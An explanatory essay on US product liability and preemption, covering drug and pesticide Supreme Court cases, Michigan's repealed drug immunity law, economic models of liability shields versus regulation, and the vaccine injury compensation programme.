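Karen Bartlett, a New Hampshire woman with shoulder pain, received a prescription for the painkiller Clinoril in 2004. Her pharmacist gave her a generic version, sulindac, made by Mutual Pharmaceutical. She developed toxic epidermal necrolysis, a rare reaction in which the skin dies and peels off. Courthouse News reported that she lost 60 to 65 per cent of her outer skin and spent 70 days in hospital. The reaction left her disfigured and nearly blind.

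The label did not specifically warn of this reaction, but Bartlett could not sue over the warning because her doctor admitted that he had not read the label, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Mutual Pharmaceutical Co. v. Bartlett*. That left her claim that the drug itself was too dangerous. The jury awarded her $21.06 million in compensatory damages.

In 2013 the Supreme Court overturned the award by five votes to four. New Hampshire law required manufacturers to ensure that their drugs were not unreasonably dangerous. Mutual could not change the active ingredient and still sell the same drug, so the only way to make sulindac safer was to strengthen the warning, which federal law prohibited under *Mensing*. Alito, this time writing for the majority, therefore treated Bartlett's design claim as a claim about the label.

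The appeals court saw no conflict because Mutual could have stopped selling sulindac. The majority rejected that argument, as Goodwin's *In Bartlett, Supreme Court Holds Plaintiff’s Design-Defect Claim Preempted* (2013) explains. A company can always avoid conflicting duties by leaving the market, so if that were enough, courts would almost never find it impossible to comply with both.

Justice Sotomayor argued in dissent that New Hampshire had required Mutual to compensate people injured by an unreasonably dangerous product, not to change its label, and that Mutual could pay them while obeying the FDA. Her argument fits strict liability well, but the majority treated the duty to pay damages as a duty to change the product or its label, as the Supreme Court had done for medical devices.

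After *Bartlett*, courts still disagree about whether patients can challenge the design of a brand-name drug, for instance by arguing that the company should have developed a safer formula before seeking approval.

| What the patient alleges | Brand-name drug | Generic drug |
|---|---|---|
| The warning was too weak | Usually allowed | Usually barred |
| The drug's design was too dangerous | Courts disagree | Usually barred |
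| The label lacked a warning already on the brand-name label | Does not apply | Often allowed |
| The batch was contaminated or wrongly made | Usually allowed | Usually allowed |

### Fosamax and the meaning of "clear evidence"

The last of the four drug cases, *Merck Sharp & Dohme v. Albrecht* (2019), concerned Fosamax, a brand-name drug that strengthens bones. More than 500 patients, including Doris Albrecht, said it had caused their thigh bones to break with little or no force. The first Fosamax fracture case to reach trial ended in a jury verdict for Merck in 2013. A judge then dismissed the others as preempted.

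Merck had stronger evidence than Wyeth. In 2008 it asked the FDA for permission to add a warning about "stress fractures", and in 2009 the agency refused. The proposed text described minor fractures that usually heal with rest, but the patients had suffered complete breaks. The patients argued that the FDA had objected to Merck's wording and would have accepted an accurate warning. The FDA ordered a warning about the more serious fractures after reviewing further evidence in 2010.

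The justices all agreed that a judge, not a jury, should decide whether the FDA would have refused a warning. Justice Breyer's majority opinion defined "clear evidence" as evidence showing that the company fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning and that the FDA then told the company it would not approve the warning. The justices did not apply this test to Merck, but a federal appeals court did in 2024 and ruled that the patients' claims could continue.

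Under *Albrecht*, a manufacturer that discovers a danger can show the FDA all its evidence and propose a warning. Patients get the warning if the agency agrees, and if it refuses, the company has a defence to claims that it should have given that warning. This defence is much narrower than protection based on the drug's original approval, and it rewards the company for reporting the danger.

### Roundup and the approved pesticide label

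In June 2026 the Supreme Court considered a product whose label does fall under a preemption clause. John Durnell, a Missouri man, had used the weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer. He blamed Roundup's active ingredient, glyphosate, and sued the manufacturer, Monsanto, for failing to warn him. A jury awarded him $1.25 million.

Before a company can sell a pesticide, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must register it and approve the label. Federal law bars states from imposing labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. It also prohibits the sale of misbranded pesticides, including any whose label lacks a necessary warning, as The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026) explains. Durnell argued that Missouri law required the same thing as this federal ban, and so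 imposed no additional or different requirement.

Seven justices of the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026). Justice Kavanaugh wrote that the EPA's approval of a label is itself a federal requirement, because the manufacturer must use that label until the agency approves or orders a change. A cancer warning would therefore be an additional requirement. He relied on *Riegel*, which had read a nearly identical clause the same way. The ruling blocked thousands of state lawsuits, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court sides with Monsanto over cancer warning* (2026).

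Monsanto had a better case for deference than Wyeth, because the regulator had repeatedly considered the question the jury answered. The EPA had held since 1991 that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer. It reviewed the question again after the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified the chemical as a probable carcinogen, and reached the same conclusion. Regulators in Canada, Australia, Japan and the European Union agreed. However, in 2022 a federal appeals court threw out the EPA's 2020 decision on glyphosate.

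Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Gorsuch, thought the majority had misread the pesticide law. Under another of its provisions, registration is only initial evidence of compliance and is not a defence to a charge of breaking the law. She reasoned that if an approved label can still be illegal under federal law, approval cannot settle what that law requires. Kavanaugh answered that the provision applies only to federal enforcement, and that the EPA does not prosecute companies for using labels it has approved.

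Jackson also doubted that Monsanto had been unable to add a warning. At least six times, the EPA had let manufacturers add state-specific cancer warnings to pesticides without prior approval. One of those manufacturers was a subsidiary of Bayer, which also owns Monsanto.

Durnell worried about dangers that emerge after approval. The majority replied that manufacturers must report new evidence of harm, and that the EPA can demand more data and must review each registration every 15 years. Anyone can ask the agency to change or cancel a registration and can challenge a refusal in court. These procedures may lead to a better label for future users, but they don't compensate people who are already ill.

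Under the decision, a state cannot make a pesticide's manufacturer pay for leaving out a warning, although a footnote in the majority opinion confirms that the state could ban the pesticide completely.

*Durnell* does not overrule *Levine*, because prescription drugs are not subject to such a clause. The law firm Dechert suggests that *Durnell*'s reasoning may extend to over-the-counter drugs, cosmetics and some foods, which are subject to similar clauses. That is doubtful for over-the-counter drugs and cosmetics, because Congress expressly preserved product liability claims when it restricted state rules on them in 1997, as Stevens noted in *Levine*.

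### Do lawsuits find hazards that regulators miss?

Stevens gave practical reasons for allowing claims like Levine's. The FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs, and manufacturers knew more about their products, especially after patients started using them. Lawsuits "uncover unknown drug hazards" and give companies a reason to report problems promptly. The prospect of compensation may also encourage injured people to come forward.

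He cited David Kessler, who led the FDA from 1990 to 1997, and law professor David Vladeck, who develop the argument in *A Critical Examination of the FDA's Efforts to Preempt Failure-to-Warn Claims* (2008). The trials behind a drug's approval are usually too small and too short to reveal rare or slow-acting harms. After approval, the FDA depends heavily on reports from manufacturers and doctors, but a patient's lawyers can force a company to hand over internal documents and can question its scientists under oath.

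Lawsuits over the painkiller Vioxx revealed more about what its maker, Merck, had known of the drug's dangers. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after one of its own trials showed that the drug increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. In 2008 Bruce Psaty and Richard Kronmal, two researchers who had advised the patients' lawyers, published an analysis of company documents from the litigation. In April 2001 Merck's own pooled analysis of two trials in people with Alzheimer's disease or memory problems had found about three times as many deaths among those taking Vioxx. They concluded that Merck had not promptly given the FDA this analysis. Merck denied acting improperly.

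The history of Phenergan also supports Stevens. Alito, who dissented, noted that the FDA's 1975 concerns about IV push came from malpractice lawsuits. In September 2009, six months after *Levine*, the agency required a boxed warning about gangrene on injectable promethazine. The agency evidently no longer considered the old label adequate, though the timing does not prove that Levine's case caused the change.

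However, lawsuits do not reliably inform the public. Most end in settlements, and companies often obtain court orders that keep their documents confidential. A patient's lawyer looks for evidence that helps their clients, which may not be what doctors most need to know. Lawsuits also usually begin only after enough people have been hurt for someone to notice a pattern.

Alito's main objection was that juries make warnings worse. He repeated Scalia's point from *Riegel* that the patients who benefited are not in court. He also noted that the FDA allows IV push for several cancer drugs much more dangerous than Phenergan, including an injectable form of mustard gas, and thought it strange for a Vermont jury to demand more for an anti-nausea drug. Juries in 50 states might reach conflicting conclusions, he argued, and manufacturers worried about all of them might add so many warnings that doctors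 stop reading them.

Breyer, who voted for Levine, also noted that some scholars had argued the cost of lawsuits could raise prices until sick people could not get the drugs they needed. He thought the FDA could study when lawsuits help and when they interfere, and issue specific rules that would override state law.

Excessive warnings are a real danger, but the FDA can limit them. If a company adds a misleading warning to its label for fear of lawsuits, the agency can reject it, and under *Albrecht* a fully informed refusal protects the company from claims that it should have given that warning. *Levine* required a company to give the FDA a chance to decide before using the agency's judgement as a defence, so it did not give juries the final word on labels.

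By the time of *Levine*, as in *Riegel*, the FDA had come to oppose such lawsuits. In 2000 it said that a planned rule on drug labels would not preempt state law, but when it issued the rule in 2006, it said that approval did preempt many warning claims. It had not asked the states or the public to comment on this change. Stevens gave the new position no weight. He also noted that an early version of the 1938 drug law would have let injured consumers sue under federal law. Witnesses had told Congress this was unnecessary because consumers could already sue under state law.

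### Michigan's 1995 statute

Michigan went much further than federal law. In 1995 its Republican legislature passed a statute, signed by Governor John Engler, under which an FDA-approved drug was not defective and its manufacturer was not liable if the drug and its label complied with the approval when the drug left the company's control. No other state gave drug makers such broad protection. Several barred only punitive damages for approved drugs, and Texas later created a presumption that FDA-approved warnings were adequate.

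The Michigan statute covered both brand-name and generic drugs, and claims about design as well as warnings. It applied whether or not the FDA had considered the danger that injured the patient. If Levine had lived in Michigan, Wyeth could have relied on the approved label even though 20 other people had already had amputations.

In 2003 the Michigan Supreme Court upheld the statute in a case brought by people who had taken diet drugs linked to heart-valve damage. They argued that the legislature had unlawfully handed its power to the FDA. The court ruled that the legislature had itself decided when a company should be liable, and had used FDA approval as the measure.

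A manufacturer lost its immunity under the statute if it bribed an FDA official to obtain or keep approval, or if the drug was sold after the FDA had ordered it off the market. The most important exception applied if the manufacturer intentionally withheld or misrepresented information it was required to give the FDA, and the agency would otherwise have refused or withdrawn approval. Because of these exceptions, legislators could say that the law protected only honest companies.

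#### How the fraud exception failed

This exception was difficult to use from the start. The patient had to prove what the company knew, that it had intentionally deceived the FDA, and that the FDA would have kept the drug off the market if it had been given accurate information. Showing that the FDA would have demanded a stronger warning was not enough, although that is a much more common response to newly discovered risks in a useful drug.

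A Supreme Court decision about medical devices then threatened to remove the exception. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), patients blamed their injuries on screws that surgeons had placed in their spines. The FDA had twice refused to clear the device for use in the spine. The manufacturer and its consultant, Buckman, then split the device into separate parts and applied again, stating that surgeons would use the parts in arm and leg bones, and the FDA cleared them. The patients alleged that the manufacturer and Buckman had lied about the intended use, and that the screws would not have reached the market without that lie.

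All the justices agreed that federal law preempted the claim. The relationship between a federal agency and the companies it regulates is a federal matter, and the FDA has its own powers to investigate and punish fraud. It may also prefer a lighter response, for example if doctors have found a valuable use for the device. If juries in every state could decide what a company should have told the FDA, applicants might overwhelm the agency with documents it did not want.

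The Michigan patients' claims differed from those in *Buckman* because the patients were suing over dangerous drugs, as patients had done for generations, and needed to prove fraud only to overcome the manufacturer's immunity. In *Garcia v. Wyeth-Ayerst Laboratories* (2004), the federal appeals court that covers Michigan held that this difference did not matter, because a state court would still have to decide whether a company had deceived the FDA, which *Buckman* prohibited.

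The judges let patients use the exception only if the federal government itself had found that the company committed fraud, so the deceived agency had to discover the deception and formally declare it. The FDA seldom does this because it can usually get a dangerous drug withdrawn by negotiating with the manufacturer, without proving that anyone lied.

The patient in *Garcia* had asked the judges to strike down the whole immunity if they struck down the exception. They refused because they thought the Michigan legislature would have wanted the rest of the law to survive. Legislators had meant the immunity to protect honest companies, but after the courts' rulings it also protected most dishonest ones.

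Two years later, the federal appeals court in New York reached the opposite conclusion in *Desiano v. Warner-Lambert*. The claimants were Michigan patients who had taken the diabetes drug Rezulin, and their cases had been combined with others in New York. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that *Buckman* had rejected a new kind of claim based solely on fraud on the FDA, whereas Michigan had kept its traditional injury claims and limited when companies could use a new defence. He saw no sign that Congress wanted to prevent a state from doing that.

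Calabresi also pointed out that juries in ordinary drug cases often hear evidence that a company misled the FDA. If patients can use that evidence to help prove carelessness, it is hard to see why they should not use it to answer a defence. Calabresi's reading of *Buckman* is the more persuasive one, although the *Garcia* judges were right that it would put some of the same pressure on companies to send the FDA too much information.

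The Supreme Court agreed to resolve the disagreement but split four to four in March 2008, with Chief Justice Roberts not taking part. The tie left the New York ruling in place without creating a national rule. Courts in Michigan continued to follow *Garcia*, so a Michigan patient's chance of using the exception depended on where the case was heard.

In 2012 the federal appeals court for Texas applied the reasoning in *Garcia* to that state's presumption for drug warnings. It held that a patient could not rebut the presumption by proving that the company had withheld information from the FDA, unless the agency itself had found fraud. An exception for deceit in a state shield may therefore not work when the deceived regulator is federal. Congress could avoid this problem by authorising such claims in a federal law. The reasoning in *Buckman* is also much weaker if a state agency or a private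 certifier grants the certificate.

#### Vioxx and Rezulin patients

In November 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American lawsuits over Vioxx. More than 30,000 people eventually received money. Many of them might have lost before a jury, since Merck had won most of the cases that went to trial, but the number of claims gave the company a reason to settle.

Patients in Michigan had used the same drug with the same label, but they generally had no viable claim to give up in return for a payment. The documents that Psaty and Kronmal analysed might have helped these patients argue that Merck had withheld information from the FDA, but under *Garcia* a Michigan court could not consider that argument without a federal finding of fraud.

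Some Michigan patients tried suing in the manufacturer's home state. Robert Rowe, who blamed the acne drug Accutane for his depression and attempted suicide, sued its maker in New Jersey. In 2007 the New Jersey Supreme Court held that Michigan's law applied because he lived and had taken the drug there, so he lost too.

Michigan's taxpayers also lost money. In 2008 the state's Attorney General, Mike Cox, sued Merck to recover about $20 million that Medicaid had spent on Vioxx, alleging that the company had misrepresented the drug's safety. A state appeals court dismissed the case in 2011, holding that it was in substance a product liability claim and that the state's immunity law therefore protected Merck.

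Rezulin patients' lawsuits had more varied results. Warner-Lambert began selling the drug in 1997 and withdrew it in March 2000, after the FDA had linked it to dozens of deaths from liver failure. Pfizer, which bought the company that year, reportedly paid about $750 million to settle some 35,000 claims, an average of roughly $21,000 each, though the injuries varied widely. The Michigan patients in *Desiano* could continue their lawsuits because a New York court was handling them, while those whose cases stayed in Michigan were subject to *Garcia*.

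#### Jobs and prices

Supporters of the 1995 law argued that it would keep pharmaceutical companies in Michigan, attract new ones and lower medicine prices. Two large drug companies then had research centres in the state, Upjohn in Kalamazoo and Parke-Davis in Ann Arbor. Both companies became part of Pfizer through mergers. In January 2007 Pfizer announced that it would close the Ann Arbor site, which employed about 2,100 people, and cut several hundred other jobs in Michigan.

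Pfizer was cutting costs worldwide, so the closure does not prove that the law had no effect. But there was little reason to expect the law to create jobs. The immunity applied to any approved drug that injured a Michigan patient, so a manufacturer in New Jersey received the same protection as one in Kalamazoo. Moving to Michigan would not have protected a company from lawsuits by patients in Ohio or California, because most courts would apply the law of the patient's own state.

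The promise of lower prices had a similar weakness. Companies generally set drug prices for the whole country, and Michigan has only about 3 per cent of the American population. Even if immunity saved companies money in Michigan, they had no need to pass the savings on to patients there. No good evidence has emerged that medicines became cheaper in Michigan than elsewhere. A national immunity law might affect prices more, but Michigan's experience cannot show by how much.

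#### Repeal in 2023

Democrats tried for years to repeal the law. The Michigan House passed a repeal in 2007, but the Republican-controlled Senate did not. In November 2022 Democrats won both chambers and kept the governorship, giving them full control of the state government for the first time in almost 40 years.

By then the opioid epidemic had given supporters of repeal another argument. Because the law protected the makers of approved painkillers, Attorney General Dana Nessel had looked for other defendants, and in 2019 she sued drug distributors and a pharmacy chain under a statute aimed at drug dealers. Supporters also argued that Michigan residents should have the same rights as people in the other 49 states. Business groups warned that repeal would bring costly lawsuits and discourage investment.

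Governor Gretchen Whitmer signed State Senator Jeff Irwin's bill repealing the immunity law in late 2023, and it took effect in February 2024. Michigan allows three years to bring a product liability claim, so the repeal came too late for people injured by Vioxx or Rezulin.

Drug companies in Michigan can still rely on a general presumption that a product is not defective if a government agency approved the feature that caused the harm. Patients can rebut this presumption, unlike the old immunity, with evidence that the drug was unreasonably dangerous. Michigan patients who take a brand-name drug can now sue over its warning, but the repeal could not change federal law, so *Mensing* still usually bars the claim if the pharmacist supplied the generic.

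## The case for a compliance shield and the evidence on it

Michigan's immunity law did not deliver the jobs and cheaper medicines its supporters promised, but there are better reasons for protecting a company that passes a safety check. Economists have studied these reasons since the 1980s. The United States has shielded the makers of childhood vaccines since 1988.

### Expertise, useful products and certainty

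Scalia argued in *Riegel* that a regulator can consider everyone a product affects, while a jury hears about one person it hurt. A 1985 article in the archive of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives two examples from 1984 vaccine trials. A $10 million verdict depended on the argument that the country should have used Jonas Salk's killed-virus polio vaccine instead of Albert Sabin's live one, which in rare cases causes polio. According to the article, that switch would probably have raised American polio cases from about thirty a year to several thousand. A $1.3 million verdict depended on the claim that the country should have used a vaccine that Eli Lilly had abandoned after an FDA committee questioned whether it worked.

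The United States did switch to the killed-virus polio vaccine in 2000, and no epidemic followed. Polio no longer circulated in the Americas by then, so the few cases of paralysis the live vaccine caused each year had come to outweigh its advantages. The plaintiff's lawyers may have been wrong in 1984 but right by 2000, which supports leaving the choice to experts, provided they keep revisiting it.

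Supporters of shields also worry that useful products will disappear from the market. A manufacturer that must pay to satisfy a regulator and then a series of juries may decide that the product is not worth selling. The risk is greatest when the public gains much more from a product than the seller earns. A vaccine, for example, protects people who never bought it, because those who did are less likely to infect them.

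The remaining argument is that a shield gives companies certainty. They can read a published standard in advance, whereas courts decide what reasonable care required only after an accident. Legal protection can also encourage companies to seek voluntary certification, as the first version of SB 813 was meant to do. The protection should appeal most to companies with the most to lose in court, which are often the ones whose products could do the most harm.

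### When regulation works better than liability

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations that determine which control works better.

- **Knowledge.** A company usually knows its own product better than a regulator does. If it expects to pay for the harm, it has a reason to use that knowledge. A regulator may know more when understanding a danger takes research that no single company would do.
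- **Ability to pay.** The threat of a lawsuit means less to a company that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause.
- **The chance of a lawsuit.** Victims may not sue if the harm appears decades later, is spread thinly over many people, or is hard to trace to its source.
- **Administrative costs.** A regulator has to check every company, including those that never hurt anyone. Lawsuits are expensive, but they happen only after harm.

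Liability usually has lower administrative costs than regulation and makes better use of what companies know about their own risks. The case for regulation is stronger when a company may be unable to pay for the harm it causes or may never be sued. A shield therefore makes most sense where the certifier understands the danger at least as well as the company and lawsuits would have little effect anyway.

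Shavell formalised part of this in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984). In simplified notation, a company spends x on care, p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and h is the harm an accident would do. Society is best off when x + p(x)h is as small as possible. A regulator does not know h for each company, so it sets one standard to suit the average, which is too strict for some companies and too lax for others.

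A company facing liability knows how much harm, h, an accident would cause, but it considers only the damages it expects to pay. It chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise x + q·p(x)·h, where p(x) is the probability of an accident and q is the chance that victims sue successfully. If h exceeds the value of the company's assets, A, then A replaces h. The company therefore spends too little on care whenever victims might not sue successfully or it could not pay in full.

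Shavell concluded that using a minimum standard and liability together is generally better than relying on either alone, because each fails in a different way. The standard constrains companies that have little to fear from lawsuits, and liability gives companies with unusually dangerous products a reason to go beyond it.

Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reached a similar result for negligence. A company that does not know how much care a court will demand may overspend to be safe, or underspend in the hope that the court will be lenient. A minimum standard can correct this inefficiency. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) completed the proof with one further, mild assumption.

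Kolstad and his colleagues also found that when companies face both regulation and liability, the efficient standard is lower than it would be under regulation alone, because the threat of lawsuits leads companies to take some care. That standard would be too low for companies that a shield protects from lawsuits. A legislature that attached a shield to an existing minimum standard without raising it would therefore get less care than before.

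### A $50 million fix for a $20 billion risk

Suppose a product has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $20 billion disaster, and the company can halve that chance by spending $50 million. The fix would cut the expected harm from $200 million (1 per cent of $20 billion) to $100 million, so society would gain more than the fix costs.

The table assumes the company cares only about its own expected costs. Under liability, it pays for a disaster whether or not it was careless, up to the value of its assets.

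| Legal rule and company | Expected cost without the fix | Expected cost with the fix | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability, assets over $20 billion | $200 million | $150 million | Makes the fix |
| Shield, and the certificate does not require the fix | $0 | $50 million | Skips it |
| Full liability, assets of $5 billion | $50 million | $75 million | Skips it |

The shielded company would spend $50 million on the fix and get nothing back. The $5 billion company skips the fix even though a court could take everything it owns, because it can lose at most $5 billion and halving the risk saves it only $25 million. A company needs at least $10 billion in assets before the fix pays for itself. Even a much richer company would skip it if victims had less than a 50% chance of suing successfully.

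These figures are a problem for opponents of shields, because the lawsuits they want to preserve would not give the $5 billion company enough reason to make the fix. Larger awards would not help, since the company already stands to lose everything. A regulator could order the fix. A legislature could require $20 billion of insurance, which would work if the insurer charged less to companies that had made the fix, but few insurers would offer that much cover for a new technology.

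Congress faced this difficulty with nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits the industry's liability for an accident, but it now also requires reactor operators to carry private insurance and to contribute to a shared pool if one of them has a serious accident. The insurance and the pool now total roughly $16 billion.

A shield could even make the disaster less likely. For example, a company with $8 billion in assets might need to make a $50 million fix to be certified. Under full liability, it would skip the fix, because skipping it costs $80 million in expected damages, while the fix and the remaining expected damages total $90 million. If a certificate removes its liability, the company would make the fix, because $50 million is less than the $80 million in expected damages it would face uncertified.

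But if the disaster happens anyway, the shield leaves the victims with nothing instead of $8 billion. A regulator that ordered the fix would reduce the risk by the same amount and let the victims keep their claim. Negligence law would also produce the fix if courts applied it perfectly, because a company that had made the fix would have taken reasonable care and would owe nothing. The case for a voluntary shield therefore depends on courts making mistakes, or on legislators being unable to impose the requirement directly.

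The calculation also changes if the certifier does not know about a precaution. Suppose the $5 billion company's engineers find a $10 million change that would also halve the risk. Making the change would save the company $25 million in expected damages under liability, but nothing under a shield. Liability therefore gives even a company that could never pay for the whole disaster some reason to look for cheap precautions, and a shield removes that reason.

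Full liability can cause the opposite problem by driving a worthwhile product off the market. Suppose the product, once fixed, is worth $500 million to society, but the company earns only $120 million of that. The fix and the expected damages together cost $150 million, so the company stops selling, and society loses a net benefit of $350 million. A shield would keep the product on the market, but the people it injures would in effect be subsidizing it. A taxpayer subsidy would also keep it on the market, and those people would still be compensated.

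### What happened when liability changed

The models do not show how large these effects are in practice. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where sudden changes in the law have let researchers compare products that gained or lost protection with similar products that did not.

The best evidence that liability can suppress useful products involves suppliers. In the 1980s the American company Vitek made jaw implants that contained a small amount of DuPont's Teflon. Many failed, and after Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, patients sued DuPont. Lawsuits over silicone breast implants added to suppliers' alarm, and large chemical companies stopped or restricted sales of materials for permanent implants. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation*, compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after this change. Implant patents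 fell by roughly a third relative to the others, while the suppliers' own patenting of polymers did not change significantly.

A polymer supplier earned very little from each implant and did not design it, so it had good reason to leave the market when lawsuits threatened. The manufacturer earns far more and controls the design. In 1998, Congress protected suppliers whose materials met the buyer's specifications but let patients keep suing implant manufacturers. The study supports a shield for such suppliers much better than one for the company that designs the product.

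Gentry and McMichael (2020), in *Responses to Liability Immunization*, used *Riegel* to study the effects of shielding manufacturers from liability. They compared device categories in which injuries were more or less likely. After the decision, approvals in the high-risk categories rose relative to approvals in the low-risk ones, which suggests that manufacturers respond to legal protection. Doctors also changed how they used devices, in a way consistent with liability moving from manufacturers to doctors. But both supporters and critics of *Riegel* would have predicted the increase in approvals, and a count of approvals cannot distinguish valuable new treatments from devices that manufacturers would previously have thought too dangerous to sell.

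The Cato Institute's *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024) summarises newer research on lawsuits against device makers. Companies that were sued introduced fewer new products, and so did other companies selling the same type of device, but the decline did not spread to other types. *Riegel* reduced lawsuits over devices with premarket approval and so prevented the fall in new products that accompanies such lawsuits. However, litigation also appeared to make companies develop safer devices, judging partly by the number and severity of reported injuries and malfunctions.

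This research found no slowdown in patenting, whereas Galasso and Luo found a large one. The kind of shock may explain the difference. A manufacturer facing lawsuits can keep doing research while delaying a launch, but one that cannot buy the material has little reason to invent anything that needs it.

The results on safety conflict too. Philipson, Sun and Goldman (2010), in *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA*, argue that where the FDA already imposes strict requirements, lawsuits may raise prices without making products safer. They studied the federal vaccine programme, which sharply reduced manufacturers' liability in 1988, and found that prices fell with no effect on vaccine safety. This finding supports a shield, but serious vaccine injuries are so rare that a modest change in safety would be hard to detect. Vaccines also receive closer official scrutiny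 than the many devices that reach patients through supplements to an old approval, so lawsuits may do more for safety where the regulator is less thorough.

Since 1994, federal law has barred most claims against the manufacturers of small aircraft that are at least 18 years old. In 2012 the economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found that the chance of an accident fell by about 14 per cent when the law took effect, probably because owners and pilots took more care once they could no longer expect to sue the manufacturer. A shield can therefore make users more careful. But manufacturers finished designing these aircraft long before the protection applied, so the study provides little evidence about how a shield affects the design of new products.

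None of these studies could measure the effect of a shield on rare disasters. If a shield raised the annual chance of a catastrophe from 0.5 to 1 per cent, several decades of records would probably contain no catastrophe at either rate.

### Childhood vaccines and the 1986 Act

The most successful American shield came with a compensation fund. In the late 1970s and 1980s, alarming television programmes led many parents to believe that the DTP vaccine, which protects against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, was damaging children's brains. Parents filed fewer than ten lawsuits against its manufacturers between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers stopped selling the vaccine. The third, Lederle, estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales. Geneticists later traced many of the supposed vaccine injuries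 to a rare form of epilepsy.

Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, which set up the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program. The program began taking claims in 1988 and now covers 16 types of vaccine, including the seasonal flu vaccine. An injured person files a petition against the government and does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A court official called a special master decides the petition.

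The Vaccine Injury Table lists injuries for each vaccine and how soon the first symptoms must appear. If a petitioner's injury matches the list, the special master presumes that the vaccine caused it, unless the government proves another cause. KFF's *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026) gives the example of chronic arthritis, which the Table links only to rubella vaccines. If an injury does not match the Table, the petitioner must show with medical records or expert opinion that the vaccine caused it.

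Successful petitioners can recover medical expenses, lost income and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Compensation Programs for COVID-19 Vaccine Injuries* (2021). The family of someone who died receives $250,000. The programme usually pays petitioners' lawyers even when the petition fails, so people with doubtful or small claims can still find a lawyer.

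Congress funds all this with a tax on every dose of 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents. The tax goes into a trust fund, which held $4.66 billion in September 2025. According to KFF, the fund took in $363 million and spent $314 million in that financial year, and it now earns more from interest than from the tax.

#### *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth*

The Act still allows lawsuits. Someone with a claim worth more than $1,000 must first go through the programme, and may then reject its decision and sue. But the manufacturer is not liable for side effects that were "unavoidable" if it made the vaccine properly and gave proper warnings. For more than twenty years, it was unclear whether a family could argue that a side effect was avoidable because the manufacturer could have designed a safer vaccine.

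Hannah Bruesewitz was six months old when she received Lederle's DTP vaccine in April 1992. She began having seizures within a day, had more than 100 over the next month, and was left with lasting disabilities. Her parents filed a petition in 1995, one month after the government had removed her seizure disorder from the Table, so they had to prove that the vaccine had caused it. They lost, and then sued Wyeth, which had taken over Lederle, arguing that the company could have sold a less dangerous whooping cough vaccine.

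In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled against them by six votes to two. Scalia, writing for the majority, read the Act as taking the vaccine's design as given, so that a side effect is unavoidable if it remains after the manufacturer has made the vaccine correctly to that design and warned people about it. He reasoned that hardly any side effect would count as unavoidable if families could always argue that a different design would have prevented the injury. He also described the Act as a bargain in which manufacturers fund compensation through the tax and are protected from design claims in return.

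Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ginsburg, replied that the ruling created a "regulatory vacuum". The FDA decides whether a vaccine is safe and effective enough to sell, but it does not require the manufacturer to adopt the safest workable design. She argued that if families cannot sue over the design either, nobody makes a manufacturer improve an old vaccine when the science improves.

The later history of the DTP vaccine is a partial answer to her argument. Manufacturers replaced it in the 1990s with a version that causes fewer reactions, even though the Act already gave them considerable protection. But official advice to doctors drove much of the change. The case therefore shows that a shield need not stop progress when a public body promotes safer designs, but it doesn't show that manufacturers would have improved the vaccine unprompted.

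#### What petitioners have received

The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that administers the programme, reports in *Data & Statistics* (2026) that special masters and judges had decided 26,670 petitions by 1 August 2026 and approved 13,310 of them, about half. Petitioners had received about $5.02 billion in 13,283 awards, an average of roughly $378,000. Lawyers' fees and costs brought the total to $5.67 billion.

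KFF calculates that the programme approved 28 per cent of the petitions it decided between 2006 and 2015, when it dismissed thousands of claims that vaccines had caused autism, and 77 per cent over the next ten years. In 2017 the government added shoulder injuries from badly placed injections to the Table. These injuries are usually mild, which helps explain why the average award fell to about $138,000 in the 2025 financial year.

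An approved petition does not prove that a vaccine caused the injury. About 60 per cent of compensated petitions are settled without the government accepting that the vaccine was the cause. The programme has compensated about two people for every million doses distributed between 2006 and 2024.

The programme also has weaknesses. A decision takes two to three years on average, and the law allows only eight special masters, although petitions have more than doubled since the early 2010s. Congress has never raised the $250,000 limits, even though prices are now more than two and a half times their 1988 level. A bill to raise the limits and add special masters failed to advance.

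#### Pressure on the programme in 2025 and 2026

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary and a long-standing critic of vaccines, said in 2025 that the programme had become a "morass of inefficiency, favoritism, and outright corruption", and promised to overhaul it. In January 2026 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped recommending six vaccines for all children. A federal court suspended the new schedule in March because the CDC had bypassed its expert advisory committee, and the government appealed in April.

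The dispute matters for liability because the shield and the fund both depend on the Table. The Congressional Research Service's *CDC's Updated Childhood Vaccine Schedule* (2026) considers what would happen if Kennedy used the new schedule as a reason to remove the flu vaccine from the Table. People injured by the vaccine could no longer claim from the fund, but they could sue the manufacturer directly. The manufacturer might still have to pay the tax, since only Congress can repeal it. Three-quarters of the compensated petitions filed between 2006 and 2024 involved flu vaccines, so removing them would end much of the system's work. It is unclear whether the secretary has the power to remove a vaccine.

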